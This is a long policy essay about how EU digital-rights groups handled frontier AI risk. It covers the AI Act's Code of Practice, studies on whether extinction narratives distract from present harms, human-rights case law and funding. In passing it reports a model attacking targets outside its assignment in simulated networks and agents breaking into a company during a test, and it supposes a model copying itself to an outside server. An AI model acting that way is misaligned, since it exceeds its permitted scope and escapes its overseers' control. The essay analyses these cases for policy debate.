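Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, in a letter published on 25 March. They ranged from conservatives to Greens and included Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states in the final talks. They wrote that they had never meant the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary, and that narrowing a law through a code of practice was undemocratic. They thought the code's drafters had confused how a model is classified with what its maker must assess. A model's capabilities help decide whether it belongs in the top class, but once it is there, its maker must assess every large-scale risk it poses, whatever the source.

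The negotiators' stated intentions are not law, and all eight had an interest in defending their own deal. But if they are right, the AI Act already listed both kinds of risk, and nobody needed to rank them.

CDT Europe examined the claim about other laws in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model that is biased against some applicants. Because the tool is high-risk, the AI Act requires the company to manage risks to rights, but only those it can reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information. The company cannot retrain the underlying model to remove the bias. If its product were not high-risk, it would not have even this limited duty.

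The other laws leave gaps as well, according to CDT Europe:

- Under the General Data Protection Regulation, authorities decide case by case whether a model contains personal data at all.
- The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

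The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the same point with a comparison to cars. Regulators set safety standards for engines instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses one.

CDT Europe also disputed the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that result holds generally, some discrimination gets worse as models become more capable, and would count as a systemic risk even under the drafters' narrow reading.

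In this second submission, CDT Europe welcomed the rule that companies must define an unacceptable level of risk and be ready to withhold a model. The same approach is central to the frontier developers' own safety policies, which they wrote mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in mind. CDT Europe called the rule "crucial" for fundamental rights and complained only that it did not apply to risks to those rights. Four months earlier the group had wanted proven harms ranked above speculative ones, but now it was mostly asking for equal treatment.

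In the last week of March, 16 organizations and individuals made that request in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included CDT Europe, ECNL, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and 5Rights itself, which works on children's rights online. Two AI safety organizations, Pour Demain and The Future Society, also signed. The signatories asked the Commission to put child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent and risks to fundamental rights back on the main list. They did not ask it to remove any catastrophic risk. They also argued that existing company frameworks were not good enough, because all but one of those cited in the drafters' explanation made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child abuse content.

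This is an exception to the pattern in the rights groups' other joint letters, which the AI safety organizations did not sign. It shows that at least two safety organizations did not see work on discrimination as competing with their own. But the evidence is limited, because the support went only one way. The four catastrophic risks already had a secure place in the Code in March 2025, so Pour Demain and The Future Society gave up nothing by signing. The drafters never proposed making loss of control optional, so we don't know whether CDT Europe or ARTICLE 19 would have signed a letter to keep it mandatory.

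EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty are not among the signatories. The list is short, and half of it is small bodies and individual academics, so perhaps nobody asked these four organizations to sign.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, also supported the documented-harm argument. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft, the company objected to the choice of compulsory risks and wanted firms to be free to concentrate on "more immediate concerns". Critics often accuse companies of using future dangers to distract from present ones, but companies can also benefit from an emphasis on present harm. Hugging Face's support doesn't make the argument wrong, but it shows that a call to focus on present harm can be a request for fewer duties as well as for better ones.

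### The final text

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome it because, in their view, it no longer ranks systemic risks. Signatories must now systematically analyse whether other dangers, such as major accidents, sexual abuse material or harm to mental health, are also systemic. The third draft listed these dangers for "potential consideration", so the rights groups had made some progress.

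But part of the ranking remained. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) still requires every signatory to assess the four risks specified in the third draft. Whether any other risk is covered depends on the company's own analysis. A company that would rather not examine discrimination closely therefore has some room to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it, although it must document its reasoning.

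Rights groups were lukewarm about the final Code. In WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Bruna Martins dos Santos, a policy manager at the human-rights group, calls the final version "more balanced" than the drafts but says the private sector's interests still came ahead of civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

Torchio and Goodgeri raise complaints from both agendas in their policy brief. They want later revisions to add discrimination to the appendix on risks. They also want model makers to send interim reports to the AI Office before release, because a regulator may now learn of a dangerous new capability only when the model is on the market. Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute contributed to the brief, according to its acknowledgements, which is a small sign that AI safety organizations could accept a longer list of risks.

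### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why headlines about extinction need not draw attention away from the victims of discrimination. If two neighbouring fields share a fixed amount of attention, one loses when the other gains. But alarm about one field can also increase the total, and some of the new attention may go to the other. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. Häggström says his own sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

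The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes. The second and third experiments also asked how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

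After reading the catastrophe headlines, people thought AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment readers thought AI slightly more capable of causing such harm. In the third experiment, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

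In the second experiment, however, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051 against 0.05). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was not significant. The earlier result was therefore probably noise, but "do not distract" in the title slightly overstates the evidence. Hoes and Gilardi are more accurate in their results section, where they report no consistent evidence of distraction.

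Two older studies offer them limited support. Häggström discusses a 2023 review by Grunewald, who looked at new policies, search traffic, social-media followers and grants after that spring's extinction warnings. Advocates and organizations working on present harms seemed to gain attention and money over the rest of the year. But ChatGPT had made every AI subject more popular, so the warnings may not have contributed to those gains. Häggström also cites an experiment by Friedrich (2023) in which people who first read about AI safety became more willing to support action on present harms. He calls neither study conclusive.

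Most of this evidence concerns the public, advocates or their funders, while the rights organizations' argument is mainly about officials and companies. Grunewald's review does cover policy, noting that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI still dealt with bias, privacy and job losses. But an American order covering both subjects is weak evidence of how EU officials spend their time. A member of the public can worry about both, but a lawmaker with one free afternoon often has to choose between meeting a disability group and meeting a bioweapons expert. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, makes the same distinction, concluding that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández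 and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

There are signs of such competition inside institutions. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophic risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The Code is a more direct example, because its compulsory list shrank from five risks to four between the second and third drafts, when discrimination was removed. A rights advocate who had predicted in 2023 that catastrophic risk would push out discrimination could claim that the third draft, in March 2025, confirmed the prediction.

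The rights groups were right to expect risks to compete for a place in the Code, but here the pressure seems to have come from a wish to lighten the rules rather than from people worried about extinction. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that at a workshop for civil society that month, a participant spoke of needing to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories likewise feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code". Risks compete if someone caps the total burden on companies, but without a cap a company can test for both prejudice and bioweapons, as the second draft required. There is no sign that AI safety organizations asked for discrimination to be taken off the list, and two of them asked for it to be put back.

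Nobody appears to have measured how EU lawmakers divide their time between kinds of AI risk. Someone could count meetings, amendments and hearing agendas by subject before and after May 2023. Without such a count, claims that catastrophic risk has or hasn't taken up lawmakers' attention are mostly guesses.

### What happened to the weak evidence

CDT Europe's doubts about the evidence were reasonable in late 2024, but later evidence has undercut some of them, particularly those about cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks, with the company's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. These were unrequested supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely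 on. A simulation without filters overstates what a paying customer could do, but the result is still relevant to both cyber offence and loss of control. By then, OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company during a test.

The evidence on AI and biological weapons is still mixed. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chairs, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This precaution does not show that the models are dangerous. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory, in which novices attempted tasks related to making a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Access to the models did not significantly increase the novices' success.

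That result supports CDT Europe, with two reservations. Fewer than 7% of either group completed all the core tasks, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting modest help from the models. The models also dated from mid-2025, and there seems to be no comparable trial of 2026 models. It is probably fair to say that CDT Europe's claim about biology has not been refuted, but that its claim about cyber risk would be very hard to defend today.

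CDT Europe cited three studies as evidence of discrimination by general-purpose models, and all three tested the models themselves. Researchers gave them different dialects, medical questions or job applications and compared the answers. None of the studies followed an identifiable person who had lost a job because of a model. Such tests are still good evidence of risk, and nobody should have to wait for victims. But the institute's simulated cyberattacks are much the same kind of evidence, so a group that accepts laboratory tests as proof of bias should probably accept them as proof of hacking too.

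The drafters put cyber offence on the compulsory list before most of this evidence existed. By the time the institute tested Astra, companies that signed the Code had been committed to assessing that risk for over a year. If the drafters had waited until the danger met CDT Europe's 2024 standard, the duty might have arrived after the models that needed assessing. Keeping discrimination on the list would not have delayed the duty to assess cyber offence.

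A focus on documented harm is therefore a fairly convincing explanation for CDT Europe's position, since the group gave its evidence, named its sources and adjusted its demands as the drafts changed. If this explanation is right, CDT Europe can be expected to take cyber misuse more seriously now than it did in 2024 and to stay cautious about claims of biological risk. AlgorithmWatch also argued explicitly for focusing on present problems, though it mixed that argument with several others. EDRi's case is less clear, because nothing in its joint letters or annual report suggests that it weighed the evidence on frontier models and found it too weak.

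## Legal methods inherited from data protection and surveillance campaigns

EDRi and many of its members learned to campaign in disputes over data protection and surveillance. A case in that field usually needs an affected person, an interference with a right named in law, a body responsible for the interference, and a remedy that a regulator or court can order. A danger that lacks one of these is hard to turn into a complaint, and people who spend their careers on complaints may stop noticing such dangers. If this explanation is right, these organizations could have neglected frontier risk without anyone deciding it was unimportant.

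### What the methods need

The simplest method is a complaint under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018. Anyone who believes an organization is misusing their personal data can complain to a national data-protection authority. The authority can demand documents, order the organization to stop, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

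Few people want to spend years on a data protection dispute, so Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit group act for them. The person normally gives the group a mandate, but member states may also let a group act without one if it believes that a use of data has infringed people's rights. In 2022, in a dispute between Meta and a German consumer federation, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a group acting without a mandate does not have to name a particular person. Specifying a category of identifiable people can be enough, but the group must still point to a use of personal data that it considers unlawful.

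Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organization to carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, even if nobody has yet been harmed. But the organization must describe what it plans to do with the data and why, and the maker of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its customers will do with the model.

Surveillance cases mostly depend on proportionality. When a government interferes with a right, judges ask whether the law allows it, whether it serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would work, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit. In 2014 the Court of Justice used this test to strike down an EU directive that made telecoms companies store records of almost everyone's communications. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland had brought one of the cases. Because the test suits deliberate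 acts that somebody defends as useful, it fits poorly when a model escapes its developer's control, which no government would claim was necessary.

Campaigners who call for a ban take the same argument further by claiming that no safeguard could make a practice acceptable. They don't need to identify a victim, but the practice must be one that lawmakers can define. "Face recognition in public places" is easier to define than "AI that might become uncontrollable", although lawmakers can find a substitute for such a definition, as they did with the AI Act's threshold for training computation.

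### The demands of November 2021

The joint statement of November 2021, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, shows how far these methods shaped what the groups wanted. EDRi and nine other organizations arranged its full text around nine goals. The last column of the table gives the closest legal method or tradition for each goal, though some could fit more than one.

| Goal | Main demands | Closest method or tradition |
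|---|---|---|
| 1. Flexible approach to risk | A way to update every risk category; new high-risk areas such as healthcare and insurance | None of the methods above |
| 2. Bans | No remote face recognition in public, emotion recognition, crime prediction or harmful profiling of migrants | Proportionality and calls for bans |
| 3. Duties for users | An impact assessment before each use of a high-risk system | Impact assessments |
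| 4. Transparency | A public register showing who uses each high-risk system, where and why | Access to the facts that complaints need |
| 5. Redress | A right to an explanation, a right to a remedy, and complaints by public-interest groups | GDPR complaints and Article 80 |
| 6. Accessibility | Requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk | Disability law |
| 7. Environment | Disclosure of the resources and emissions behind each system, including its training | Environmental reporting |
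| 8. Standards | No political decisions by private standards bodies | Consumer and product-safety work |
| 9. An Act for everyone | Data protection for people under guardianship, no exemption for the EU's large databases, more staff for regulators | Partly data protection |

Goals 2 to 5 and part of goal 9 come fairly directly from data-protection and surveillance work. Access Now openly took the GDPR as its model. In the group's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*, the policy analyst Daniel Leufer called the GDPR the "golden standard" and hoped the AI Act would also set a global standard.

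The strongest sign of this influence is the groups' complaint about the Commission's draft. The Commission had based it largely on product-safety law, under which the maker checks a product before selling it. The signatories objected that the draft gave affected people no individual rights and placed most duties on developers, although much of the risk came from how customers used the systems. This objection was sound for cases such as a welfare office buying fraud-detection software, but catastrophic risk may arise while a developer is still building a system, before it has any customers. The signatories wanted to keep developers' duties and add duties for customers, but their extra effort went into the part of the law that matters less for frontier AI.

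In Goal 1, however, the groups asked for a law that could respond to "future developments and emerging risks for fundamental rights". The draft let the Commission add systems to the high-risk list only within eight fixed areas, and gave it no similar way to extend the bans. The groups wanted a single procedure for adding to all of these lists, with written criteria.

Under the procedure the groups wanted, the Commission could propose new bans without reopening the whole law. If some AI systems started copying themselves to other people's computers in 2028, for example, it could propose a ban on them. The groups' wording would have covered a threat to life from such systems, because life is a fundamental right under the EU Charter. The final Act requires the Commission to review the list of bans regularly, but adding one still takes new legislation.

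Two other demands could have helped with frontier risk, though probably nobody designed them for that. One would have let public-interest groups complain about systems that undermine fundamental rights "or the public interest", so a complaint would not have required an identifiable victim. The other would have made developers publish the energy they used for training, which could have let outsiders spot unusually large training runs.

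The Future of Life Institute was one of the 115 organizations that signed, according to the list AlgorithmWatch published. An AI safety organization therefore supported the rights groups' main text in 2021, although none appears on their 2023 letters or on the Omnibus letter. The institute evidently saw no conflict between that agenda and its own, though its signature doesn't show that it considered the text sufficient.

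### Two complaints compared

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold police forces a tool for searching them. In May 2021 Privacy International, Homo Digitalis, the Hermes Center and noyb complained about the company to authorities in five European countries. All but noyb signed the joint statement six months later.

The complaints against Clearview fit this method closely. Under the GDPR, a woman in Athens can ask Clearview what data it holds about her. If it sends back her photographs, she can prove that it affected her. The law gives special protection to data used to recognize faces, and she never consented. Clearview is responsible because it decided to collect the pictures, and the remedy is to delete them and stop collecting more. The complaints led to decisions in 2022, when the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined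 the company €20 million and ordered it to delete such data, although it is difficult to collect a fine from a company with no European office.

Suppose a developer reports that an experimental model tried to copy itself to an outside server during a test. A rights group in Vienna fears that next year's model will succeed and wants to stop the developer from going ahead without better safeguards.

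The group has no victim to represent, because the model has not yet harmed anyone in Austria, though everyone there might be at risk if it escaped. A company whose network an AI agent had already broken into could complain about that attack, but not about the next model.

A rights group could challenge an AI developer over data protection. This can be surprisingly effective. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. But OpenAI was able to restore the service by changing how it handled privacy, which a developer can do without making its model any easier to control.

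The AI Act is a more natural basis for the complaint. It lets anyone complain to a national authority about an AI system, which is part of what the groups had wanted in 2021. But the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Act gives only companies that build products on these models an explicit right to complain. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office an alert. The Viennese group can write to either body, but neither has to open a case.

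The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model once it is for sale, but that is too late if the model escapes from the laboratory before then.

The group must then explain how the harm would occur. Clearview's copying was itself the interference, whereas harm from an escape would depend on several uncertain steps. The next model would need the ability and the tendency to copy itself, the safeguards would have to fail, and the copies would have to do damage. The developer could reply that its test was artificial and that it had since fixed the problem. The group could not easily check this, because the evidence is in internal test records and the AI Office must protect the trade secrets it receives.

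The AI Act's exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. It would not cover a model on sale to the public, although it might cover a version built only for a defence ministry. The problem is also not specific to frontier AI. If an intelligence agency ran the face-recognition system, a GDPR complaint would probably face a similar exemption.

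### The duty to prevent deaths

Data-protection law is only part of human-rights law, and judges have long required governments to act to prevent deaths. On 28 April 1993, methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed nine relatives of Öneryıldız, a man who lived nearby. Two years earlier, an expert report had warned that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The city council tried to have the report set aside and opposed calls to bring the tip up to standard.

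The leading judgment on such failures is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2004. The Court, which is not an EU body, hears claims that states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. In this case, which concerned a rubbish tip, it found that the right to life obliges governments to protect people in "any activity, whether public or not" that may put lives at risk. Governments must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, with rules adapted to the activity and its level of danger. Many AI safety organizations want something close to this for data centres.

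*Budayeva and Others v. Russia*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, applied the duty to protect life to natural hazards. Experts had repeatedly told officials that the mud dam protecting the town of Tyrnauz needed repair, or that the town at least needed observation posts to warn residents. A district official predicted record losses. The government provided no money for repairs before the mudslide of July 2000, and the Court found a violation. But the danger was familiar. According to the Council of Europe, mudslides had occurred there every year since 1937. The judges gave governments more freedom over natural events than over dangers that people create, which would help a claimant in a case about AI.

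In both cases the disaster had already happened when the claimants went to court. The Court normally examines a violation only after it has occurred. Someone who complains of a future violation must offer convincing evidence that it is likely to affect them personally, and even then the Court accepts such claims only in highly exceptional circumstances.

A 2024 climate case tested how far judges would relax this rule. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, four older women and an association of more than 2,000 others argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Court rejected the women's individual claims under the rights to life and to private and family life. To qualify as victims, they had to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection.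 Heatwaves had harmed their quality of life, but the judges thought the women could protect themselves with reasonable measures. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law*, a journal article on the case, argues that the judgment in effect shuts individuals out.

The association succeeded. It had to be lawfully established, defend human rights as part of its purpose, and genuinely represent people at risk, but it did not have to prove that any member would qualify as a victim. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that climate change concerns all humanity, that its harm may be irreversible, and that those who will suffer most have little say in today's decisions. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the government had not set a carbon budget or another measurable limit on national emissions.

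The following year, the European Court of Human Rights dealt with uncertain science in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups, companies and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste near Naples, in an area with about 2.9 million inhabitants. The Italian government argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any claimant's illness. The judges did not require that proof. Officials had known of the general risk for years, and investigating it was part of their duty. Otherwise, a government could escape the duty by failing to do the research. In a post on the law blog Strasbourg Observers, Heri (2025) highlights this "risk-based approach to causality".

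### How a case about frontier AI might go

The Viennese group could use these judgments to sue Austria rather than the developer. It would argue that the most capable models are dangerous, that the government knows this, and that the existing rules are too weak. The government's knowledge would be fairly easy to prove, since the EU's own Code of Practice lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must assess. *Öneryıldız* would provide a list of the rules a government should have, and *Cannavacciuolo* would help answer the objection that nobody knows exactly how a model might cause deaths.

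The group would have more trouble showing a "real and imminent" risk to life. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights described this as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close enough in place and time. People near Naples had lived among toxic waste for years, and the government did not dispute that dioxins are dangerous. The Swiss association could cite the scientific consensus on climate change and treaties in which governments had accepted the problem. Experts still disagree about whether AI systems will ever escape human control in a way that kills people. A case about AI-aided weapons might be easier because the harm is familiar, but the evidence on how much AI models help is mixed.

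Standing would probably be the first obstacle. Five associations joined the Italian case, and the European Court of Human Rights denied standing to all of them. It held that the standing it had granted the Swiss association applied only to climate change, and it saw no other special reason to let the five act for their members. A group working on AI could argue that AI, like climate change, concerns all humanity and may cause irreversible harm. The comparison is reasonable, but in the Italian case the court refused to extend the exception to pollution affecting millions of people.

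Austria would also have a defence on the merits, because governments may choose how to meet their duty. It could point to the AI Act and to the difficulty of controlling a laboratory in California. Under current law, the claim would probably fail at the European Court of Human Rights.

National courts may be more open to claims about future harm. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the government cut greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had brought the case under the European Convention on Human Rights, and it did not have to wait for the harm to occur. But Urgenda could hold the government to a target with wide scientific and political support, and there is no comparable numerical target for the risk of losing control of AI.

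### Barred or only unfamiliar?

The case law suggests that legal methods did not bar rights organizations from working on frontier risk. *Öneryıldız* was decided 17 years before the groups drafted their statement, and its principles could have supported demands for licensing and supervision. A campaign also doesn't have to satisfy the rules for a lawsuit, so a group can ask the Parliament for a safety duty without finding a victim, just as the 2021 signatories asked for bans on whole categories of systems.

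If data-protection habits were the main cause, the drafters from outside digital rights should have taken a different approach. They did bring their own subjects to the statement, which has a whole section on accessibility and detailed demands on standards, migration and policing. ANEC, the consumer group, works on product standards, which aim to prevent accidents before a product goes on sale. Yet the statement has no demand about severe accidents with highly capable AI. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the groups wrote the text a year before ChatGPT, and a joint statement may leave out things that one drafter wanted.

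Unfamiliarity with arguments about future harm is a more plausible explanation. The judgment in the Swiss climate case lists ClientEarth, Greenpeace Germany and the International Commission of Jurists among the interveners, but no digital-rights group. Lawyers who knew how to argue about future harm mostly worked outside digital-rights groups. EDRi and its partners could still have asked for help, since the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists had signed the 2021 statement.

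The methods probably mattered most because they made familiar cases easier to bring than new ones. A lawyer who has written ten GDPR complaints can reuse much of the work for the eleventh. A right-to-life case about AI would need technical experts and new legal arguments, and it could fail before any judge considered the danger itself. EDRi, which has a small policy team, may have found it easier to take another face recognition case, whatever its staff thought of frontier risk.

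## Who pays for rights work on AI, and how few people do it

Familiar work is also easier to fund. Many European rights organizations depend largely on grants from private foundations, most of which say they fund democracy, human rights or social justice. A project on police face recognition fits these aims better than one on whether AI models help people make viruses, so a group that needs its grants renewed has good reason to propose the face recognition project.

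These organizations also have few staff and many laws to track, which could lead them to make the same choices even if their funders had no preferences.

### A small pool of foundations

The most detailed study of this funding is the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* The Fund, which then had 14 partner foundations and 30 grantees, surveyed its grantees, did desk research and interviewed 11 European foundations that had not joined it. It published the results in June 2023, soon after the extinction statement.

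The survey was voluntary and had no set format, so the answers are hard to compare. The Fund surveyed only its own grantees, and it promised not to show their answers even to its partners, because grantees feared they would lose grants if they talked openly about money. The Fund exists to raise money for this field, so it has an interest in describing the field as short of money.

Grantees named 41 philanthropic funders but relied heavily on three: the Open Society Foundations (founded by George Soros), the Bosch foundation in Germany, and Luminate, which belongs to the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. They depended on these three most for core funding, which pays for salaries and rent rather than a particular project. Two-thirds of the grantees also had money from at least one of the Fund's own partners. Many grantees said they would have to cut back or stop their AI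 work without another grant from the Fund.

Few of the funders had an AI programme, and most described their field as "democracy". The Fund found that a foundation usually moved into technology only when a trustee or programme manager pushed for it. At one foundation the subject seemed "too complicated" and "too technical". If it was already hard to interest such funders in discrimination by algorithms, it would probably have been harder to interest them in loss of control over AI.

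An earlier study, the European AI Fund's *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?*, dates from 2021, when the Fund had a shorter name and had supported 24 organizations. It recommended paying for five things:

- investigations and storytelling that bring the consequences of AI to life for the people affected
- positive models for using AI democratically
- work at national level
- research to test whether claims about AI are true
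- scrutiny of AI in the public sector

None of these is about highly capable AI, although testing claims could include claims about dangerous capabilities. The study drew partly on interviews with academics and civil society groups, who most often prioritized investigations and strategic litigation. The Fund was therefore asking groups about spending priorities while deciding which of them to fund.

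The European AI & Society Fund says its annual income rose from €1.5 million to €5.5 million after its launch in 2020. Every partner foundation has a seat on its steering committee. The Fund has awarded €13.6 million in total, and its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that it raised €10 million of new money in 18 months. These two figures can't be added together, because the €13.6 million is money paid out and the €10 million is money raised.

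The grants are small. In 2024 the European AI & Society Fund awarded €3.5 million to 45 organizations and 14 fellows, or about €59,000 per recipient (*Our impact in 2024*). It later spent €1.8 million on renewing 14 grants for two years (*€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*). Each group therefore gets about €64,000 a year, roughly one salary.

### What the Fund asks for

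The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* has three objectives: a stronger community of public-interest groups, more money for the field, and better coordination between groups and funders. Its overall aim is to "break the stranglehold of tech corporations" on AI. Besides flexible funding, the Fund plans targeted grants on climate, labour and "our social fabric".

One call for proposals from the European AI & Society Fund offered up to €60,000 for work on "social justice objectives" in carrying out the AI Act, according to the Fund's website. Another, launched in July 2026, offers €2 million for work on public attitudes to data centres, jobs and young people. The Fund's *Building Narrative Power* says the Fund chose these topics because opinion research suggests they are the issues the public cares about most.

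These calls are the best evidence that funders influence what groups work on. A group could not easily use either call to pay for work on bioweapons or loss of control, and a group short of money will look first at the funding available. But the calls came years after the 2021 joint statement, so they cannot explain its agenda and at most helped to keep it in place.

The European AI & Society Fund also treated general-purpose models as part of its subject. It commissioned a report on enforcing the AI Act, *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*, which argues that enforcement could make products like ChatGPT "address the systemic risks they pose to society". A group that wanted to work on the systemic-risk rules could have quoted that sentence in a funding application. It is less clear whether the Fund would have paid for work on catastrophic risk in particular.

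### EDRi's accounts, before and after Open Society cut back

In August 2023 several news outlets reported that the Open Society Foundations planned to end large parts of their work inside the EU. Alex Soros, who had taken over as chair from his father, denied in Politico that the foundations were leaving Europe. Grantees had told the Fund they were worried about this kind of change.

EDRi's accounts give some idea of what happened to one large grantee's funding. The table compares figures from EDRi's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) with those for 2025, but only for some donors.

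| Source of income | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Luminate / The Omidyar Group | €334,107 | €71,305 |
| Open Society Foundations | €310,973 | €108,937 |
| Open Society Justice Initiative | none listed | €105,876 |
| Ford Foundation | €191,930 | €154,839 |
| MacArthur Foundation | €170,365 | €126,571 |
| Network of European Foundations | €132,000 | €240,000 |
| European AI & Society Fund | €126,220 | €128,434 |
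| Stiftung Mercator | €67,474 | €192,915 |
| Aspiration | none listed | €225,510 |
| Vodafone Germany | none listed | €250,000 |
| **All income** | **€2,160,459** | **€2,467,057** |

Open Society's main grant to EDRi fell by 65%. The fall is 31% if money from the Justice Initiative, Open Society's legal arm, is included, but EDRi used that money for grants to four of its members for work on secure communications. Luminate's contribution fell by 79%. Two years of accounts aren't enough to explain these falls, which may partly reflect timing, since foundations often pay multi-year grants in uneven instalments.

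EDRi made up the difference partly with corporate donations, which rose from about €54,000 to €417,000. Vodafone Germany was the largest single donor in 2025. Smaller groups may have had a harder time. epicenter.works' *Transparency Report 2023* lists €158,913 from Open Society, by far the largest of the grants it names. In 2025 EDRi gave six members €6,000 to €10,000 each for organizational needs, which for some meant stopgap money for running costs.

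The change in EDRi's funders is also a rough test of whether funders set its agenda. Its four largest funders in 2023, Luminate, Open Society, Ford and MacArthur, supplied 47% of its income that year and 23% in 2025, counting the Justice Initiative as part of Open Society. If those four had been keeping EDRi away from frontier risk, it might have shown some interest in the subject as their share halved, but its 2025 strategy and annual report contain no sign of this.

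Three things weaken this test. Foundations that largely shared the old funders' interests supplied much of the new money, and EDRi probably still hoped to keep the old funders. Two years is also a short time for a network of more than 60 organizations to change direction.

### The money behind AI safety organizations

AI safety organizations have mostly had other donors. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal FDP party and critical of the extinction debate, writes that three billionaires have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in organizations that research existential risk. They are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in 2022. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late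 2025.

Comparing those hundreds of millions with the Fund's €13.6 million does not show whether the safety side outspends the rights side. The larger sum is worldwide, covers many years and went largely to research, much of it in America and Britain. It does not show what anyone spent on influencing EU law. The smaller sum leaves out everything that foundations give to rights groups directly, and the Fund provided only about 5% of EDRi's income in 2025. Comparing Amnesty International's worldwide income, which is more than €300 million a year, with PauseAI's budget would make the rights side look like the bigger spender.

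The EU's lobbying register doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two sides, because non-commercial organizations report their total annual budget and largest donors rather than what they spend on lobbying. The entry for an American group with a few people in Brussels therefore mostly reflects the group's size at home. A fair comparison would count the salaried policy staff working on EU law on each side, and nobody seems to have published one.

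The best-known case is the Future of Life Institute, which the Fund's 2023 review describes as largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation. But Politico reported in March 2024 that the institute had received cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. That is about 250 times EDRi's income in 2025, though the institute works worldwide and also makes grants. An organization with that much in reserve can spend years on a danger that may never materialize, while a digital-rights group on a two-year grant has to show results before the money runs out.

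The 2023 review found little contact between the newer foundations built on tech fortunes and the established European ones, with exceptions such as Luminate. No donor known mainly for AI safety appears in EDRi's accounts for 2023 or 2025. Perhaps none offered money, or perhaps EDRi would have refused it. So nobody has really tested what EDRi would do if given money to work on frontier risk.

### Few people, many laws

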